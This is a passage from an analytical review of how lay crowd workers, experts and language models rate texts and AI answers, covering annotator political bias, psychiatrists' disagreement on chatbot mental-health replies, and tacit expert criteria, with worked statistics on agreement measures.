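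People's beliefs about a model can affect how they respond to it, even when its answers stay the same. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that models persuaded people less when people thought them biased. In the study, researchers warned Republicans that language models might lean left and Democrats that they might lean right. Persuasion is different from rating, but an annotator who knows which company made a model could mark its answers down for the same reason. This is a good reason to hide the source from both lay and expert annotators.

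### Beliefs and labels for human-written text

The most detailed evidence on annotators' beliefs concerns text written by people rather than models. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 crowd workers rated how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. The workers then answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

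Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.574. Those beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in workers' average ratings of these posts (r² = 0.33). The ratings had a correlation of −0.441 with conservative politics and 0.528 with the belief that hate speech does harm.

Among these workers, conservatives and those with higher racist-belief scores were more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic. These differences are particular standards, the p_ij in the earlier formula, so correcting for each worker's overall leniency or severity wouldn't remove them.

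It is less clear whether these are personal standards in the strict sense. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for people's own perceptions and did not define toxicity, so workers who consulted their beliefs were following the instructions. The differences were also mostly of degree, since both Black and white workers found the anti-Black posts very offensive on average (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5).

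A second experiment, with 571 posts and 173 workers, more closely resembled ordinary annotation. Workers with racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the researchers did not report an association with political leaning for those posts. The fifteen hand-picked posts in the first experiment may have brought out stronger political differences than a typical dataset would.

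Strictness can also depend on the topic. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six crowd workers label German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. One worker labeled 65% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, while the other five labeled between 18% and 33%. On comments cheering for the far-right AfD party, the same worker was about as strict as the others. The workers' politics may have differed, but the researchers didn't ask about them, which they list as a limitation.

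Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared feminist and anti-racism activists with crowd workers and found that the crowd workers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech. Experts on hate speech, such as these activists, often hold strong views about it. The result doesn't show that the activists were right, but it is evidence against the idea that strong opinions always produce harsher labels.

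For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) had 784 crowd workers judge whether sentences from American news used biased wording, with ten workers per sentence. They told the workers to set aside their personal preferences. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.21, but higher between workers with similar politics, especially liberals. So the workers' politics seem to have affected their labels despite the instruction.

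Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) had eight master's students label the same 1,700 sentences for the second dataset, BABE, described in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*. The students counted as experts because they had at least six months' experience with media bias and training in taking a politically neutral view. They agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, with an alpha of 0.39 compared with 0.21. A majority of the students labeled 43.88% of the sentences as biased, compared with 59.88% for the crowd, and the students marked fewer than half as many individual words.

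Perhaps the students had learned to tell biased wording from merely strong language, while some crowd workers objected to any sentence they disagreed with. The crowd workers also earned a small bonus for every word that at least one other worker had marked, which may have encouraged them to mark too many. Either way, the students' better agreement doesn't show that they were neutral. They discussed their labels every week for the first three weeks, which could have brought all eight to the same view, neutral or not. The researchers also discarded the labels of an annotator who couldn't explain them well enough. They concede in a footnote that they can't guarantee an expert's neutrality, and only assume that experts can set politics aside "to a substantial extent".

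None of these studies measured how much experts' beliefs affect their labels, the way Sap and colleagues did for crowd workers, so the evidence doesn't show that experts are less political. But it makes the third premise doubtful, because lay annotators clearly bring opinions too, and there is no evidence here that their opinions are weaker than experts'. The premise now depends on the hope that lay people's opinions cancel out in large numbers.

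### Whether more raters cancel bias

Lay annotators are cheap, so a client can hire many and average their ratings. This removes the quirks that differ from person to person but leaves the ones they share. Suppose an answer has a true score, and every rater's score differs from it by a shared bias b plus a deviation of his own. The deviations are independent, average zero and have variance v. The mean of k raters then misses the true score by b plus the average of their k deviations. If we square this and take the expected value, the cross term vanishes because the deviations average zero, which leaves

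error = b² + v/k

In the earlier formula, v covers severity, particular standards and chance, while b is hidden in the estimate of quality, q_i. Hiring more annotators reduces only v/k.

Suppose that lay raters have a shared bias of 0.8 and a variance of 1, and that experts have a shared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.81. The expected squared errors are:

| Raters | b² | v/k | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
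| One lay rater | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Five lay raters | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 100 lay raters | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| One expert | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three experts | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Five lay raters do about as well as one expert, so they are the better buy if they cost less. But no number of lay raters can bring the error below 0.64, while two experts would bring it down to about 0.45. Lay raters in this example therefore can't replace experts at every level of accuracy, though a client who tested only small panels might conclude that they can.

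These numbers are invented, and with different ones the same formula could favor lay people. Which group has the larger shared bias, b, depends on the criterion. If the ratings are meant to measure what helps tenants, for example, lawyers who all dislike bullet points have the larger b. For factual accuracy, lay people probably do, because they miss many errors and trust a confident tone.

Majority voting can make a shared weakness worse. If each worker independently has a 30% chance of noticing a factual error, a majority of five will notice it only about 16% of the time, and larger panels do worse still. If each worker has a 70% chance, a majority of five will notice it about 84% of the time. Hosking and colleagues combined several workers' error labels by taking the most common one, so a single careful worker may have reported some of the errors missing from the workers' column. For finding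 errors, following up every flag can be better than counting votes.

Annotators' political opinions cancel out in the average rating if the panel is balanced. Suppose liberals rate a certain answer d points above a midpoint, conservatives rate it d points below, and everyone else rates it at the midpoint. In the first experiment by Sap and colleagues, 59% of the workers were liberal and 29% were conservative. A panel with those proportions would average 0.59d − 0.29d = 0.3d above the midpoint, regardless of its size. A client can fix this by recruiting more conservatives or giving their ratings more weight, but only after asking annotators about their politics.

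Even this assumes that the midpoint is the right answer, which it may not be. Some questions, such as how left-leaning an argument against the death penalty is, may have no right answer. If there is no true score, b has no meaning, and the panel's average shows only how people like its members see the text. A client may want exactly that. Spinde and colleagues hired crowd workers for MBIC because they wanted to know how a broader public perceives media bias. A larger panel measures this more precisely, as long as its members resemble the public. But when an expert disagrees with such a panel, the disagreement alone doesn't show that either is mistaken.

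### Crowd majorities compared with experts

The size of the shared bias varies a lot from task to task. Snow and colleagues averaged crowd workers' ratings of emotions in headlines and needed only two workers to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but nine on surprise. On fear, ten workers still fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.689 compared with an expert's 0.711. A few more workers might have closed that gap, so it doesn't prove that shared bias limits how accurate the average can get. The comparison also can't detect a shared tendency to rate every headline too high, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

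A recent result for hate speech is also favorable to crowds. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert label 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the workers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. Someone who answered "not hostile" every time would have agreed with the expert on 70%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still fairly high at 0.73. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the workers had been unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where they had split.

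The expert also agreed with individual workers more (an average kappa of 0.65) than the workers agreed with one another (0.47). This fits the idea that each worker has quirks and that the expert's judgments are close to what the workers have in common. But it doesn't rule out a bias that the expert and the workers share.

These workers had been screened, however. The researchers recruited eight and dropped two after a qualifying test, one for failing attention checks and one for agreeing too little with the others on whether comments were hostile. Such screening removes careless workers, but it can also remove people who disagree with the majority. Still, some screening seems necessary. For *Why They Link*, Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2026) tested 200 workers who held Amazon's "Master" status, a mark of a good record on its crowdsourcing platform. Asked why each of five tweets included a link,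 57 workers got fewer than four right.

Crowd workers did worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026). The researchers, three PhD students trained in political science, labeled texts for 14 tasks from published studies, such as recognizing negative campaigning. They then gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students clearly less, despite several checks on data quality.

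The two results are compatible. Hakimi and colleagues compared an expert with the majority of a small, screened group whose members had each labeled hundreds of comments using two yes-or-no questions. Nakamura and colleagues gave each worker only 20 texts, so workers had little practice. They also had many hard cases, because half of the texts were those the language models disagreed about most.

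The students were also an unreliable benchmark on some tasks. They agreed closely about negative campaigning (an alpha of 0.869), but their alpha on whether a text used emotive rhetoric was −0.022, no better than chance. A crowd worker's disagreement with a student about emotive rhetoric is therefore weak evidence of an error. Crowd workers also disagreed with one another more about the texts that divided the students, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the texts and the instructions rather than from annotators' opinions. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts may have no single correct label.

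How much better experts do than lay annotators can depend on the task's difficulty, even when the subject is familiar to everyone. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had crowd workers, students and an expert label German restaurant reviews, and trained language models on each set of labels. In the simpler task, annotators chose which aspects of the restaurant a sentence praised or criticized, such as food or service. The best model trained on the expert's labels scored 86.39 out of 100, and the same model trained on the crowd's majority labels scored 85.64. In the harder task, annotators also had to mark the exact words that named each aspect, and the scores were 71.47 and 65.46. Experts had labeled the test sentences in both tasks, which may have helped the model trained on expert labels but doesn't easily explain why the gap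 was much larger in the harder task.

Two of the students in this experiment also misread the guidelines in the same way. Whenever a review didn't mention the prices or the atmosphere, they labeled it "neutral" on those points instead of leaving them blank. Three students annotated each sentence, and the majority decided the label. Wherever those two worked on the same sentence, they would have outvoted the one student who had understood the instructions.

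## Experts who disagree because they hold different professional views

The third lawyer in the earlier example deducted points for a doctrine that other lawyers with the same training accept. If experts often disagree for reasons like his, a rating depends partly on which school of thought the hired expert belongs to. Psychiatry is a good field in which to look for such disagreement, because psychiatrists hold several views of what good treatment is, and no laboratory test can show whether a reply to someone in distress is good.

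In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate models' replies to imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how ill each user was and how openly he described his problem. In one version, a man with a drinking problem mentions only that his routine after work has become more elaborate. In another, he admits that he is drinking far more than he used to. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

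The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. Then each of them scored all 360 answers on eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written what. Every point on every scale had a written description. The agreement between the psychiatrists (A, B and C) and their average scores came out as follows:

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | A | B | C |
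|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Seriousness of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
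| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline, and all eight are well below that. The lowest is for boundaries, which covers whether an answer makes clear what a language model can't do and when the user needs a professional.

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. They concluded that the psychiatrists disagreed because each had applied a coherent clinical philosophy, so the low coefficients didn't come from error and more calibration wouldn't remove the cause. If that is right, it is strong evidence for the argument's first premise, that experts rate by their own standards.

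### Stated views and actual scores

Psychiatrist A put safety first. A began by checking whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless answers even if they missed a chance to help. This fits A's scores, which were the highest overall (4.19 on average). But putting safety first could just as easily have made A the harshest of the three, and the same priority would then have explained the low scores.

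B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a cold answer may make a person close the chat and not try again. But B's averages on those two factors, 3.65 and 3.73, are close to B's averages on the other six. B's scores for empathy and boundaries also correlated at 0.901, even though a warm answer needn't contain a disclaimer. These scores look more like one overall impression entered several times than a special concern for empathy.

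C stressed cultural context, which none of the eight factors measures. C also described a more specific rule for boundaries: to give a high score only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, and the other 28 must have averaged about 3.6 to produce C's mean. We would expect this pattern if only those 28 contained a reminder. C connected the rule to culture, reasoning that a model can't know a user's circumstances, but a psychiatrist with no interest in culture could have the same rule.

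Jafari and colleagues also claim that C consistently saw the answers as both inadequate and dangerous, because C gave the lowest scores for quality and the highest for harm. This claim depends on a high harm score meaning more harm. They interpret the scores that way in the results section, but on the scales in the appendix, a 5 for seriousness means "No foreseeable harm" and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The methods section also defines 5 as the best score on every factor, and the psychiatrists had the written descriptions in front of them as they rated.

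On the scales printed in the appendix, C rated the answers safer than either colleague did. If the safety scale ran the other way, A, the psychiatrist who put safety first, would have rated the average answer close to the most dangerous score possible while giving it 4.28 for correctness. The appendix is therefore probably right, and C thought the answers were very safe, not very warm and lacking a disclaimer. A psychiatrist can reasonably think so, but it isn't the view the researchers attribute to C.

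Nor was C the strictest in general. Without boundaries, C's average over the remaining seven factors is 3.85, slightly above B's 3.79.

### One scale, two readings

The case for principled disagreement therefore depends heavily on the boundaries scale. The description for a 2 on that scale was "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and the description for a 4 was "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". An answer that contains no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and advises the user to see a therapist would meet half of each description.

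C marked answers down for lacking a disclaimer. A in effect went by the other half of the description for a 4, telling the interviewers that an answer was appropriate if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2. If either of them was applying a personal standard, it was probably A, the more lenient rater, since the description for a 4 asks for a role statement and A didn't insist on one.

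A and C may well have a real and lasting disagreement about what an AI owes its users. But the scale was unclear, so each of them had to decide whether the disclaimer mattered. Clearer wording could have kept their disagreement out of the scores.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied how chatbots respond to a user who is sliding into psychosis. Four trained psychology students marked the first reply in which a chatbot recommended both ending the conversation and seeing a mental health professional. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.17) because they differed over whether recommending treatment was enough. The researchers then split the criterion into any recommendation of professional help and explicit advice to use the chatbot less or not at all. When two coders independently applied the new definitions to a sample, kappa was 0.68 for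 the first and 0.90 for the second.

Splitting the boundaries scale might not have worked as well with psychiatrists, who may hold their views more firmly than students do. Still, a criterion with two parts can evidently produce very low agreement even when raters don't have conflicting philosophies.

The negative alpha for boundaries is also weaker evidence than it looks. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can be negative just because one rater is stricter. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they differ by 2 points each time, a squared difference of 4. Two scores drawn at random from the pooled scores are equal about half the time, so their expected squared difference is about 2. Alpha is then roughly 1 − 4/2 = −1, even though neither rater's scores varied.

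The real scores were much like this. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers A scored 4 and to 89% of the others, so C's score depended very little on A's. The intraclass correlation of 0.087 also indicates a weak relationship. Its numerator is the average covariance between the raters' scores, so a small positive value means that the scores tended to rise and fall together slightly.

Most of the disagreement about boundaries behaves like s_j in the earlier formula, a rater's general severity, except that it applies to only one factor. Because every psychiatrist rated every answer, C's strictness would have had little effect on which model scored best. But if a developer set a pass mark of 3 for boundaries, nearly every answer would pass on A's scores and at least 92% would fail on C's.

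### Similar answers and imagined patients

Even without any dispute over wording, the coefficients might have been low because the answers were too similar. Suppose the raters' differences and chance together have a variance of 0.5. If answer quality has a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If four competent models write answers of nearly the same quality, so that the variance in quality is only 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, though the raters disagree no more than before.

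The psychiatrists' scores for a typical answer were fairly close. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores lay, on average, from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, and the figures for the four models ranged from 0.50 to 0.55. However, similar answers don't explain why A's average for empathy was a point and a quarter above C's.

The same measure was higher for answers about suicidal thoughts (0.598) than for answers about ADHD (0.461). The researchers suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a model should be, which would mean that expert ratings are least dependable where mistakes do the most harm. The difference is 0.14 points but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26, and the comparison uses the lowest of ten categories, ADHD. The highest was hallucinations, at 0.602. The answers about ADHD may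 also have been more uniformly good, since three raters who all want to give a 4 or a 5 have little room to disagree.

In the interview, B suggested that experts may instead disagree because they know nothing about the user and have to imagine one: "I might imagine a different person than you do." The same answer may suit one patient and harm another, so two psychiatrists with identical philosophies could score it differently.

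A much larger set of ratings supports B's explanation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether model answers met particular criteria in OpenAI's medical benchmark. When the user's message was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, physicians split on 28.0% of the cases. When the message was complete but medicine had no certain answer, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). If rival schools of medicine were the main source of disagreement, one would expect physicians to split more often on unsettled medical questions than on settled ones.

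That isn't quite decisive, because physicians who disagree about a treatment may still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty, and a criterion may require only that. But physicians' general leniency or strictness also mattered very little in these data. The physician making the judgment accounted for 2.4% of the variance, compared with 15.8% for the criterion being judged.

The remaining 81.8% combines p_ij, the raters' particular standards, and e_ij, chance. Nobody can separate them, because no physician judged the same case twice. The share due to chance could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Jafari and colleagues didn't collect repeat ratings either, which they list as a limitation. C's 2s are so uniform that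 C would surely have given most of them again. We can't tell whether the other scores would stay roughly the same, as they should if they reflect professional views.

The interviews can't fill this gap, because they came after the ratings. The interviewers asked the psychiatrists why their scores had differed from their colleagues', and the researchers then searched the transcripts for explanations of the statistical patterns. Most professionals can give a principled reason for a score they have already given. It would be a harder test to ask the psychiatrists for their views first and then predict their scores from those views. Jafari and colleagues recommend that annotators declare their approach in advance, but to label the ratings rather than to test the theory.

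Another problem is that each philosophy had only one representative. In their professional profiles, A and B both described their theoretical orientation as biopsychosocial, which means they consider biological, psychological and social causes together. C listed this too, along with a cultural orientation. Yet the averages of A and B differ by 0.43 points, while those of B and C differ by 0.12. To show that philosophy explains the scores, a study would need at least two psychiatrists from each philosophy, and those who share a philosophy would have to agree more closely than those who don't. Jafari and colleagues present their result as an existence proof that needs replication with other panels, which is fair given that they had only three psychiatrists.

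### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

Mental health professionals can agree much better than this, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience judged the chatbots' behavior, with three judging each conversation. Their alpha across all five aspects of safety was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists across all eight factors.

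The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the instructions settled the question A and C had disagreed on. If a chatbot failed to tell or remind the user that it was an AI, the clinicians were to give it the middle grade, "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. They would have known to enter that grade whether they thought disclaimers were essential or pointless, so their agreement shows that they could follow the rule but doesn't show that the rule was right.

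In 27.5% of the disagreements between two clinicians, one gave the best grade and the other the worst. The worst item on the form determined the grade for each aspect, so a difference over a single item could produce opposite grades without any broader difference in professional views.

The form may not fully explain the agreement among the six clinicians. They all worked for Spring Health and had trained together, so they may already have shared a view of what a chatbot should do. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations. The experiment had no group of outsiders using the same form.

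### Three communication experts

Jafari and colleagues had no lay annotators, so their results can't show that psychiatrists are worse raters than other people. Three lay people might have disagreed even more. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) includes both therapists and members of the public, and both groups tended to rate models' answers above those of human therapists. But it has only 23 responses from therapists, too few to show much about how closely the two groups agree on particular answers.

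The fullest comparison concerns empathy, and it uses replies that people wrote, not models. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts in communication rated them on 21 questions from four existing or new schemes, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or dismissed the other person's feelings. The researchers compared these ratings with those of crowd workers and of language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used weighted kappa, with the penalty for a disagreement growing with the square of its size. The results for some of the questions were:

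| What the question asked about | Between experts (median pair) | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Turning the talk to oneself | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

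Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across all questions, with a median of 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha for the three experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78. The median kappa was 0.33 between the experts and the crowd and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. The figure for Gemini is slightly inflated because the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings rather than with a single expert's.

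These experts had less preparation than the psychiatrists. They received a brief overview and the same questions as the crowd workers, without the long calibration that is usual in their field. They probably agreed better in part because many of the questions concern things visible in the text, such as whether a supporter asked a question or gave advice. Agreement was lower on whether the supporter had communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, which is closer to what the psychiatrists had to judge. The replies also came from strangers whose skill varied widely, and more variation in quality raises kappa, as it does the intraclass correlation.

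### Agreement from truth or from schooling

All three experts co-wrote the paper. One was a senior professor who had led hundreds of workshops on empathic communication. Another was a junior scholar who had trained with that professor. The third was a senior professor who had published on social support. If the first two agree, it may be because they independently notice the same thing in a conversation or because the junior scholar learned from the professor what to look for.

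Training together can't account for much of the experts' agreement, judging roughly from the published figures. Kumar and colleagues list the kappa for each pair of experts but don't reveal which pair trained together. The three pairs' median kappas over the 21 questions are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.54. The second pair agreed most closely on 14 of the questions, so it may well be the teacher and the student. But whichever pair it was, the other two still have medians of at least 0.54.

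The experts may still share a broader kind of schooling, since all three know the same research literature and its ideas about good listening. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "we all wish things were different", which the experts counted as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed that it was dismissive, another thought it validated the person's emotions, and two others saw it as encouragement to say more or as a sign of understanding. In their own guidance for language models, the researchers recommend a similar phrase, "We all need help sometimes", after the supporter has acknowledged the person's feelings. A reader needs to have learned the theory to know why the first phrase is a fault and the second is good practice.

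That guidance also complicates the comparison between Gemini and the crowd. Gemini's prompt included several pages of it, along with three conversations that the experts had already scored. The crowd workers got much less, and most got no comparable instruction. Some of Gemini's advantage may therefore come from the guidance and expert-scored examples in its prompt.

Crowd workers did comparatively well on one of the four schemes, for which they had received up to an hour of training with feedback. Their kappas with the experts on its three questions were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, all above the crowd's overall median of 0.33. On warmth and concern, they agreed with the experts' middle rating better than the experts typically agreed with one another. Kumar and colleagues stress that the training didn't bring the workers up to expert level. That is true for exploring the person's feelings, where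 the experts reached 0.76. The scheme also used only a three-point scale, so the training may not be the only reason for the better results.

Lay people can apparently learn to agree. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), trained lay annotators rated therapy transcripts for qualities such as empathy and rapport. Their intraclass correlations were all at least 0.60, more than twice the best figure for the three psychiatrists. The texts and questions were different, but the result shows that high agreement isn't necessarily a sign of professional insight.

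Kumar and colleagues also compared the ratings on six questions with how the recipients of the replies said they had felt. These questions asked how far a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted, cared for and so on. The crowd's ratings agreed with the recipients' reports at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts' at only 0.11, although the experts agreed fairly well among themselves on the same questions. Taken at face value, these results mean the experts shared a standard that was only weakly related to the recipients' feelings.

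However, the recipients may have been too polite. They mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and the crowd workers also rated replies higher than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions. Weighted kappa counts a difference in generosity as disagreement, so experts who correctly identified the most comforting replies but scored all the replies lower would still show poor agreement. A correlation between the experts' ratings and the recipients' reports would help to distinguish harsher scoring from disagreement about which replies were most comforting, but Kumar and colleagues don't give one.

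In a later experiment by the same team, reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), ordinary participants reliably judged replies that met the experts' criteria to be more empathic. This suggests that lay people can recognize much of what the experts value, at least when they compare replies, even though they often fail to write that way themselves. But a report from the person who asked for help is still more direct evidence of whether a reply comforted them than an observer's judgment of its empathy.

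## Standards that experts apply but do not state

The three psychiatrists could explain their views when the interviewers asked, but experts may also judge by tacit criteria, standards that guide a judgment but that the judge can't fully put into words. A housing lawyer might read an answer about a deposit, feel that no competent colleague would write to a tenant that way, and take off a point without being able to name the sentence that bothered her. She may not know whether her unease comes from thirty years of seeing what goes wrong in such cases or from a dislike of an unfamiliar style. Tacit criteria also matter for the argument's fifth premise, because written instructions can only rule out a standard that somebody has named.

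An unstated standard isn't always tacit. A lawyer, for example, may not think of a standard until she reads an answer.

### Criteria before and after reading the answers

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for good answers to three requests from their field. They wrote the first criteria after seeing only the request, then revised and extended them after reading answers from three models. Ten lay people who had once consulted a dietitian or had help with their studies and five language models did the same.

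The experts' first lists of criteria contained a lot of professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to provide less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and protein. A lay person wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The language models' lists mostly restated the original request.

The dietitians' first lists had no criteria about whether the answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers they added an average of 4.2 each. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers listed visual formatting at first, though the lay people did. After reading the answers, the dietitians added an average of 1.4 criteria about formatting and the teachers 1.8. So the experts cared about presentation, but a scoring form based on their first lists would have left it out.

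Some of the late additions look like personal standards. After reading explanations of quadratic equations, one teacher wrote that an answer should not describe the role of the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that determines the number of real solutions. Another wanted answers to include its implications. Either could be good teaching, depending on the student.

However, the answers may have created some of these criteria rather than revealing them. The interviewers invited everyone to add to their lists, and reading a bulleted answer will make most people think of bullet points as a criterion. All participants in a field read the same three answers, and the criteria of experts, lay people and models became more alike afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. Showing different answers to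 different experts would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a standard that an expert already held should appear whichever answers she reads.

Participants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues often knew what they liked or disliked but found it difficult to turn the reaction into a clear criterion, which is the closest the study comes to showing tacit knowledge. The researchers didn't test whether the criteria led to more reliable scores. They also used answers from 2024 models, and better-written answers might provoke fewer complaints about presentation.

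### Predicting an expert's scores from stated criteria

If experts can state the criteria they score by, a reader who knows those criteria should predict their scores better than one who doesn't. Lin and colleagues tested this with a language model as the reader. After their nine experts had scored the business proposals, each filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each of six qualities (such as innovativeness and market size), and their reasoning on some examples. The researchers then added this information to the model through model editing, which changes selected numbers inside a model and is normally used to insert facts.

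Adding an expert's stated criteria to their background made the model match the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one, and helped for one. The largest drop was for expert G, where the share of exact matches fell from 31.67% to 18.33%. Adding the experts' reasoning didn't help either. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' judgment is partly tacit, so their written rules capture only some of it.

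Most of the drops are small. The percentages for G would fit a test of 60 scores, in which case the model went from 19 matches to 11. By the same reasoning, the model would have lost only one to three matches for each of the other six experts whose results got worse. The direction is still fairly consistent. If adding criteria were as likely to help as to hurt, at least seven of eight results would drop about 3.5% of the time.

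Even if the effect is real, it has several possible explanations besides tacit knowledge. The experts, like the psychiatrists, may have justified their scores after the fact, or their standards may have changed before they wrote the criteria down. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few cases, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many.

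An expert's scores are hard for a model to match exactly when she matches her own earlier score 37.5% of the time. The best result from editing with background alone was 38.57%, for expert I. A model could therefore have learned an expert's standards quite well and still have a low exact-match rate.

Raters without deep professional intuitions also change their verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three LLM judges the same pairs of chatbot conversations three times with identical instructions. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the experts' 37.5%, because the tasks and scales differ, but it shows that a rater's verdicts can vary a lot without any change in what the rater knows or values.

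Another explanation is that the model was poor at reading the proposals. Lin and colleagues used only one small model, with 8 billion parameters, and one editing method. Averaged over the experts and stages of editing, the model matched only 4.10% of the scores for innovativeness. Random guessing would match more on any scale with up to 24 points, so the model's errors must have been systematic. The researchers think qualities like innovativeness are harder to score because they require outside knowledge and value judgments, while others can be judged from the proposal itself. But the model matched 34.47% of the scores for market size, which nobody can estimate well from a proposal alone.

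The best evidence for tacit criteria may be the researchers' comparison with a model fine-tuned on examples of an expert's scores. For expert D, fine-tuning reached 45.92%, while editing reached 20.31%, whether it used the background alone or both the background and the criteria. So D's scores contain a pattern that a model can learn from examples but didn't get from D's description. But the pattern could be as simple as D's habit of giving mostly 3s. A program that always gave D's most common score might have done as well, but the researchers don't report that result.

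The experiment also didn't test the model with another expert's criteria. If those had lowered the accuracy for G just as much, the likely cause would be the extra text rather than anything special about G's judgment. The experiment is compatible with tacit knowledge but gives little reason to prefer that explanation to the alternatives.

### How experts weigh the same criteria

One can also infer an expert's standards from her choices. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five annotators with doctorates or master's degrees read long AI-written research reports answering questions about computer science. For each question, the annotators gave three reports gold, silver and bronze medals, and could declare ties. The researchers told them to follow their own preferences.

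Two annotators ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports. They agreed on 55.0% of the pairs when a tie declared by only one of them counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half-credit for those cases raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because half-credit for all the remaining 45% would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Full credit would fit the reported figure, and would mean the annotators picked opposite winners in 17.1% of the pairs.

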